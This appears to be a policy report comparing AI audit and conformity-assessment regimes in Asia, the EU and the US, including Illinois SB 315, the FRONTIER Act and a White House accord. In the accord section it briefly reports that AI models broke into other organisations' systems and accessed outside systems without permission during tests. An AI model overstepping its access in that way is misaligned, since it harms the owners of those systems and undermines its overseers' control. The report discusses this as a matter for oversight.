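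The participants found that deciding what to test took much of the effort, because the risks that mattered depended on the use. Hardly anyone had suitable test data ready, so people and AI models had to create realistic and difficult cases. Checking only the final answers was often not enough, and checks at intermediate steps helped testers locate faults. Many testers needed AI models to grade the answers because people could not read them all, but they had to check those grades against human judgement.

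These lessons about method are useful, but they do not show how often such applications fail, because each pair chose its own risks and tests, and the organisations had volunteered. The Foundation opened a sandbox in July 2025 to continue the pairings. Like the pilot, it lets companies try out testing and does not certify them. Singapore has better evidence of actual use than the international declarations offer, but has not yet produced a common test that a second auditor could repeat on another company's product.

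### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and lending decisions, must manage its risks, be able to explain its results and keep it under human oversight. They only have to make an effort to obtain outside verification or certification in advance, but public bodies must give priority to verified products when they use high-impact AI. A vendor of hiring software could therefore sell to private employers without an audit but might need one to win a government contract. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so there is little evidence yet of how well the law works.

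Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, relies on cooperation. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law contains no fines and does not require companies to commission audits. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming that companies may follow. Nine of the first 24 organisations to report under the Hiroshima code came from Japan, more than from any other country, by Bogen and colleagues' count.

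Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Technical guidance from February 2024 set pass marks for the assessment. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. By the end of March 2025, the authorities had registered 346 services.

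This gives China a pass mark and a regulator who can keep a product off the market, both of which the voluntary programmes lack. A company may assess its own service instead of hiring an outsider, but regulators then review the assessment. The tests cover discrimination and other harms to users, as well as political content that the state wants to suppress. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not their scores, so a buyer cannot tell whether a service barely passed, or whether it lost marks on discrimination or on politics.

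### Why a test in one country rarely counts in another

A vendor that sells its CV tool in Singapore, Seoul and New York would prefer to test it once. Under mutual recognition, each government would accept an assessment made under another's rules. A crosswalk, which is less ambitious, is a table that matches the items in one framework with those in another. Singapore and NIST published one in 2023 for AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A vendor that has recorded its fairness tests for AI Verify can look up which parts of the NIST framework those records address. This saves paperwork, but neither framework has a pass mark, so an assessment under one gives the other country no verdict to accept.

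There is no clear case of one government accepting another's test of an AI system in place of its own. AI testing lacks the kind of shared standard that supports such recognition in consumer electronics. Since 2021 Singapore and Finland have recognised each other's cybersecurity labels for smart devices such as cameras, and Germany later made a similar agreement with Singapore. These schemes draw on the same European standard, so each government knows which requirements a labelled camera has met.

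No comparable standard exists for the CV tool. A fairness test in Singapore would probably compare Chinese, Malay and Indian applicants, while New York City's law uses American categories of race and ethnicity. The tool could pass in one city and fail in the other without either auditor making a mistake. Even if the two governments agreed on a maximum gap between groups, the vendor would still need new data because the groups differ.

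*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American, European and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI. All nine call for risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety plan published in some form, but they differ in which models and risks they cover. The American state bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and other catastrophes, while the EU adds risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A model's most dangerous abilities do not depend on the country, so regulators on both sides could use the same test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. But an assessment written only for an American state would still be incomplete in Europe. CSIS also finds no clear agreement on whether to require developers to get a third-party evaluation.

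The format of an audit can cross borders more easily than its criteria. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that AI auditors should use the accountants' ISAE 3000 standard, which would make their reports more credible and easier to use in other jurisdictions. The EU already drew on the standard for compulsory audits of very large online platforms. By Brown's account, the large accounting firms could handle the procedural questions in those audits, but there were hardly any criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to develop its own. Brown works for BABL AI, an audit firm that lobbied for this approach. A regulator in Seoul could therefore read a European report, know how much assurance it offers, and still have no reason to accept the auditor's limit for bias. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are also easier to use across borders, because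 national accreditation bodies have long-standing arrangements to recognise each other's work.

Government testing bodies are working on the criteria through an international network, and the Paris Call's signatories want it to help make results more comparable. In a 2025 exercise, its members used a shared method to test models in ten languages. They found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and that people still had to check the grading done by AI models. A regulator would need to know that its own testers would reach the same result with the same method before it could rely on a foreign test.

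## Assessment required by European Union law

In the European Union, one assessment of a CV-screening tool will cover all 27 member states, whereas a vendor that sells the tool in Singapore, Seoul and New York may need three. This is because the EU regulates AI as a product, much as it regulates toys and medical devices. From December 2027, its AI Act will require an assessment before a company puts most kinds of high-risk AI system on the market. In seven of the eight areas of use that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the maker will assess its own system, though many readers take the Act to require an outside audit.

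### Requirements in law, detail in standards

EU product laws share a template called the New Legislative Framework. The EU built the AI Act on it partly so that a product containing AI would not need two separate assessments, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body.

Under this template, the law sets only essential requirements. For high-risk AI, these requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor of the CV tool must check its training data for bias and address any it finds, but the Act does not set a maximum gap between men's and women's scores.

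Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it does not. The presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. Companies may ignore the standards, but then they must show some other way that they comply.

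The committees that write the standards therefore have a lot of influence. How they choose to measure bias could matter more to job applicants than anything in the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the Commission was not making the process open and accountable enough, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged more transparency.

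### The route to CE marking

The CE marking on a product is its maker's declaration that the product meets EU law. For the CV tool, the route to it has seven steps:

1. The vendor works out whether the tool is high-risk. Hiring is on the Act's list. There is an exemption for systems that do only minor tasks, such as sorting files by date, but it does not cover systems that profile people, as a tool that scores applicants does.
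2. The vendor designs the tool to meet the essential requirements and sets up a quality management system, which covers matters such as testing, data handling and who is responsible for what.
3. It writes technical documentation that describes the design, the data, the tests and the known limits.
4. It carries out the conformity assessment, or has a notified body do so where the law requires one.
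5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and applies the CE marking.
6. It registers the tool in an EU database, most of which the public can read.
7. It monitors the tool in use and reports serious incidents. If it modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

A system that keeps learning after its sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. The EU uses this rule to deal with assessments that go out of date as systems change. It works better for a vendor that can predict how its tool will change than for one that switches to a new language model every few months.

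### Who needs a notified body

A notified body is an organisation that a member state designates to carry out assessments the law requires. Article 43 of the Act specifies who must use one.

| System | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or official substitutes | 2 December 2027 |
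| AI that reads medical scans | A notified body, as medical-device law already requires | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of the CV tool does its own assessment, without a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for hiring, education, credit, policing and several other uses must follow a procedure called internal control. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its documentation against the essential requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. In auditing terms, this is a first-party assessment. The provider does not have to send anyone the result before selling the tool, though an authority can demand the file later and fine a company that broke the rules.

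Lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because, according to the Act's preamble, Europe's professional certifiers had experience of product safety in 2024 but little of risks such as discrimination. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. For now, a vendor could not volunteer for an official assessment, because states designate notified bodies using a list of codes, and outside regulated products the only codes are for biometric systems. An employer who wants a third party's opinion of the CV tool has to rely on a voluntary audit or certificate. The CE marking includes a notified body's identification number if one took part in the assessment.

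Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on a station's cameras, falls in the one listed area where outside assessment is possible. The provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission may issue instead. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system, so the shortage of standards makes outside assessment compulsory.

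Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then carries out periodic audits. It can have full access to the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also ask for access to the model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Together, these provisions allow more access than most outside evaluators of frontier models get.

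The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, so the incentives that corrupted audits in Gujarat apply here too. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this reliance on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. There are two exceptions. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisor acts as the notified body. The second exception, which is new, covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and systems that form part of a very large online platform. For these, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body, which the provider still pays. This would remove the provider's choice of assessor, but it will apply to few systems.

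Medical devices get the fullest outside assessment, though mainly because of older law. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease generally needs assessment by a notified body under the EU's medical-device rules, which have caused delays of their own. The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment and gives the notified body much of the access to data and models described in Annex VII, so the manufacturer should need one procedure instead of two.

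AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law already requires a third-party assessment. A medical app in the lowest risk class, which its maker can certify alone, therefore stays outside the high-risk rules even if its model is unreliable. Jacobs and colleagues argue that classifications borrowed from other laws do not properly account for risks specific to AI, and they question whether some of the borrowed procedures suit AI. Their concern is plausible because lawmakers wrote many of those procedures for machines and materials that do not change after the sale.

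Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A toymaker can do this for a toy with high-risk AI only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's essential requirements.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules and carry no CE marking. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer's own staff may do the testing.

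The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The developer chooses the evaluators, who must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep their systems secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

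A developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified testers, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify either exception in its report to the AI Office.

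The first exception is sensible for small updates, but the developer itself makes the comparison. The second could matter more because there are so few qualified testers. A developer with demanding security terms might search in good faith and find no one, and the model could still go on sale.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow basic rules of conduct. These terms address several of researchers' complaints about access, but they provide for evaluations rather than full audits. The Code calls for external assurance of a company's overall risk management only where appropriate.

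OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the first to sign the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the terms on evaluators. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how it does so.

Signing does not prove compliance either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. There were none for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them.

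Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, with access that can include source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An evaluation by experts the AI Office chose would be far more independent than one under the Code, but the Act provides for such evaluations when documents are insufficient or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, not as a routine step before release.

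The AI Office now also supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, as many chatbots are, except for some uses such as medical devices and policing. It can inspect premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. A company that obstructs it can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

### The Digital Omnibus

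Those powers come from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

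The Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The preamble attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. It says that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The case for delay is strongest for biometrics, because without standards a provider would have needed a notified body and could not have lawfully sold its system if none was available. The case is weaker for the CV tool, because its vendor could have assessed it without a notified body or standards, though at greater expense and with less certainty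 about the result.

Some critics think the changes go too far, and others think they don't go far enough. In late 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to halt its wider package of changes to digital law, which they saw as a threat to existing rights. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus is largely cosmetic, so that Brussels has "only bought (itself) more time".

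The delay could also have lasting effects, because the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could sell it to private employers for years without the conformity assessment it would need if it launched a month later. Regular updates will end the exemption for some products, but the exemption also gives vendors a reason to avoid redesigns that might make a tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

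### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. This first standard covers the provider's quality management system, so it will help the CV vendor organise its work, but it does not specify how to test for bias or how accurate the tool must be. A biometric provider cannot avoid a notified body by applying this standard alone.

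The shortage of notified bodies is harder to measure because the Omnibus describes delays but gives no count. Its remedies suggest that the system was far from ready. The rules on designating notified bodies had applied since August 2025, but only the Omnibus added the list of codes that defines what each body may assess. A certifier that works under several product laws can now submit a single application for all of them, and can combine it with an application under a product law that allows this.

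The Omnibus also lets existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products assess AI under their current designation, if authorities have already checked their independence and their competence to do the work. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months, by late January 2028. The duties for AI in medical devices start about six months later, so the authorities will have to process applications quickly to avoid delays in assessing AI that reads medical scans. The time is shorter for biometric systems, whose providers need assessors in place well before December 2027. Few certifiers can have much practice at testing face recognition against requirements that do not yet have standards.

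## Audit laws and pledges in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. State laws, a bill in Congress and voluntary promises address some of the same issues, but they differ greatly in how binding they are. Illinois is the first state to require developers of the most capable models to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but no law requires them to keep that promise.

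Most of these measures do not cover ordinary products such as the CV-screening tool, which may fall under New York City's Local Law 144 on bias audits of hiring software.

| Measure | Status | Who is covered | Outside check | How often | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | An auditor checks compliance with the law | Yearly | The public and state officials, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
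| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | As in Illinois | None required; developers describe how they use outsiders | No schedule | The public, through the developer's own documents | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | As in Illinois | As in SB 53 | No schedule | As in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Auditors and verification organisations | None required | No schedule | No audit to publish | Unregistered auditors may not sell audits |
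| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Nobody yet | None; a state commission studies licensing | No schedule | State legislators | None |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | An auditor checks whether the developer follows its safety framework | Yearly | The public, with redactions; federal officials | $1 million a day |
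| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Bill | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A licensed IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | At least every six months | Federal officials in full; the public, with redactions | $1 million a day |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | An auditor or evaluator checks safety controls | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | None |

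### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its audit rules apply to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

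The law deals with catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. Hiring discrimination would not count, no matter how many applicants it affected.

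From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, tests for and reduces those dangers, protects the model from theft, and manages risks from its own use of the model. Every year, an outside auditor must examine whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties and related ones, such as publishing a report with each new model.

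If a company's framework promises to test before every release whether the model can help with biological weapons, the auditor would look for the test records and check the dates. If the company skipped a test, the auditor would have to describe the lapse, explain it and recommend improvements. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the test was hard enough. An auditor therefore has more ways to find lapses when a company's promises are precise than when they are vague.

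The auditor must have worked with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The report must disclose individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but the law doesn't expressly bar someone who owns shares in the developer from the audit team. The developer chooses the auditor and can pick a different one the next year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for the law firm's clients, predicts that few candidates will qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

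The auditor can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer might reply that "materials" means documents. The developer may also make the auditor read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor with no notes would struggle to show a reviewer how they reached their conclusion.

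The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy as well. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The law has no procedure for settling disputes over redactions.

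Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties against a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of yearly revenue or more. Bad publicity from a critical report may worry a large developer more than the Illinois fine.

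Because the framework and audit duties start on the same day, an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois law to examine. Informative reports may not appear until late that year or in 2029. A developer could also comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has recognised as equivalent, but the federal rules would have to require outside audits at least as demanding as those Illinois requires.

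### California, New York and Virginia

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish similar frameworks, but they don't require an audit. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer could write that it brings in outside testers when its safety team sees a need, and it would comply even if that happened only once in two years. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A future auditor could compare these reports with the company's records.

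California has since passed laws about auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026) by GovBuddy, a bill-tracking service. He signed AB 1405 the same day, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), with requirements for expertise and credible methods. The state's Government Operations Agency will run the framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting state law and one for going well beyond it.

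AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit. If the ban is that broad, it could apply to firms that audit hiring software as well as those that examine frontier models. The Coalition campaigns for such laws, and its experts testified in favour of auditing standards at the California hearings.

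California therefore regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois does require this, but it does not set up a register, and no public body checks in advance whether an auditor has the "demonstrated competence" the law requires. If California's register works well, a developer could use it to find an auditor for Illinois. The register will be of little use if its standards are weak, and California has yet to develop them with outside groups.

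Virginia has gone the least far. HB 797 directs a joint commission of the legislature to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider such a law in early 2027.

### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it in July 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though its backers could reintroduce it.

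The bill has the same computing threshold as the Illinois law but counts spending as well as revenue. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit under the bill but would be too small to fall under the Illinois law.

The yearly audit would be much like the one in Illinois. An outside auditor would report whether the developer had followed its published framework, and would have an explicit right to see staff and systems as well as records. The largest developers would also need a federally licensed IVO to judge whether the framework, and the company's efforts to monitor and reduce risks, were adequate. A company could do well on the audit and badly on the IVO's review, or the reverse.

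Suppose Company A's framework allows it to release any model that cannot guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon. The company tests each model for this ability before release, keeps good records and gets the right signatures. The auditor would report that the company had complied with its framework. The IVO could still find the framework inadequate, because a model that helps with all but one of the steps could be very dangerous to release.

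Company B has a much stricter framework. It will not release a model that helps with any of the hard steps, and outside experts must test each model for six weeks before the company's own engineers can use it. The IVO judges the framework adequate. In March, with a rival about to launch, the engineers start using a new model after four days of testing. The auditor would have to report a material deviation, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

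The two jobs overlap somewhat. The IVO would examine the developer's practices as well as its documents, and the developer would have to tell the government what the IVO concluded about its compliance. An IVO might therefore catch Company B too. The yearly audit matters most for developers that are large enough to need an auditor but too small to need an IVO. Such a developer could pass its audits for years with a weak framework, provided it met the government's minimum requirements.

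The IVO judges a model's safeguards adequate if, with them in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test will be hard to apply consistently. One IVO might estimate that a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Another might put the chance at one in a million, an expected toll of one death a year. Neither could prove its estimate, and both would have to weigh it against benefits that are also uncertain, such as faster drug research.

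Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods in its licence application. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find every part of the plan adequate and would set minimum requirements for all assessments. Letting IVOs propose their own methods would allow those methods to improve quickly. But developers would choose which IVO to hire, so they might look for the one with the least demanding methods.

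Once an assessment was complete, the steps would be:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

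Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction in the published report, and the Under Secretary would decide whether it was justified. The bill would also require an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had gained a new ability.

The bill's penalties are stricter for violating a framework than for writing a weak one. A developer that ignored its own framework could be fined up to $1 million a day. It could also be fined for refusing to hire an IVO or blocking its access. But the bill sets no fine for a framework that meets the government's minimum requirements, even if the IVO considers it inadequate. The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations but need not accept them, unless the Under Secretary's regulations make some of them compulsory.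 Company B would therefore be in more immediate legal danger than Company A, even though Company A's models may pose the greater risk.

The exception is when an IVO thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Fines for defying an order could reach $10 million a day. The Secretary could not use this power if Company A's model seemed dangerous but the danger was not imminent.

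The bill partly addresses the problem of lenient auditors. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that would have worked. This gives an IVO a reason to report weaknesses even to a client it wants to keep. However, the threat depends on someone else discovering the weakness. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the bill does not require regular checks on a sample of assessments.

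The first IVO assessments would probably be slow to arrive. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once an IVO with spare capacity was licensed, developers would have a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the duty to hire an IVO might not take effect until the second half of 2028. The delay makes sense because few organisations could do the work. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on the market's capacity and independence.

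The bill would also displace state laws on the same subjects, which Trahan's office identifies as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Federal audits would start a year after enactment, so if the bill passed soon, the Illinois audits might never begin.

### Federal testing before release

For now, the federal government's own checks are voluntary. Under agreements from May 2026 and an executive order that President Trump signed in June, developers can submit new frontier models for government review before release. Such an evaluation would not normally show whether the developer had followed its own safety framework.

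Government testers don't depend on developers for business, but they can face political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the federal testing centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. If the White House wanted a favoured company to launch on time, testers who reported to it might find it harder to raise problems. The FRONTIER Act would not remove that danger, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses the IVOs.

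### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump, but Microsoft did not sign it.

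Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
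4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible structure, and large companies already use something like it for their finances.

The accord has no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Elon Musk of xAI said the companies had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). In the same article, Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that broke its word, but he also thought companies could not simply ignore such a promise while calls for regulation were growing. Eight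 days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for compulsory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

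The auditors will therefore start a month before the companies must have minimum standards in place. They could use that month to learn how each company works, or to warn it that a draft standard is too vague to check, but they could not report whether it met a standard that did not yet exist. The standards are also internal, so a company could write easy ones for itself. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually come from the industry body that some of them are planning.

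It is also unclear what the auditors are supposed to examine. According to Mascellino, the accord asks them to assess whether the controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the task as checking whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The White House's December statement refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". These would be different jobs. If a company uses a filter to block instructions for making weapons, an auditor of its controls would check that the filter was on and caught what it should. Someone monitoring the model's safety would also want to know what the model would do if an attacker got past the filter.

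Besides the gaps that Desai noted on qualifications and independence, the accord leaves open how much access the auditor gets, how often audits happen, which models they cover and whether anyone outside the company can read the results. A company could keep its December promise either by hiring a consultant to read its safety policies for three weeks and report privately to the board, or by hiring an experienced team, giving it access to models, staff and internal records for a year, and publishing the findings.

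## The case that assurance speeds deployment

Audits can keep bad AI systems out of use, and their supporters expect them to increase the use of good ones too. Brundage and colleagues argue that uncertainty about whether AI is trustworthy can discourage people from using it where it would help and make them more likely to use it where it is dangerous. They predict that rigorous audits would lead to "more confident investment and deployment". Several of them work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI, which would gain business if companies and governments accepted this argument.

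The argument depends on four claims:

1. Distrust is holding back AI systems that would do more good than harm.
2. An audit can tell those systems apart from the harmful ones.
3. Buyers, insurers and regulators act on the result.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of the audits.

Audits will not speed deployment if any of the first three claims is false. If only the last is false, they will still speed deployment, but the losses will outweigh the gains.

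### Lemons and signals

Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection. In 1970 George Akerlof explained it with used cars. A seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", meaning a bad car, but a buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less. Eventually, most of the cars left on sale may be lemons. Similarly, an AI vendor knows far more than its customers about how often its product fails.

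A good seller can escape this trap by sending a signal that is too expensive for a bad seller to copy. A long guarantee can do this because a seller of bad products would lose money on repairs. An audit can also be a signal. Suppose a certificate would bring a vendor £100,000 in extra profit before paying for the audit, which costs £30,000. A vendor with a 90 per cent chance of passing would expect £90,000 and apply, while one with a 20 per cent chance would expect only £20,000 and not apply. But if a lax auditor passes 80 per cent of bad products, a vendor with a bad product would expect £80,000 and apply too.

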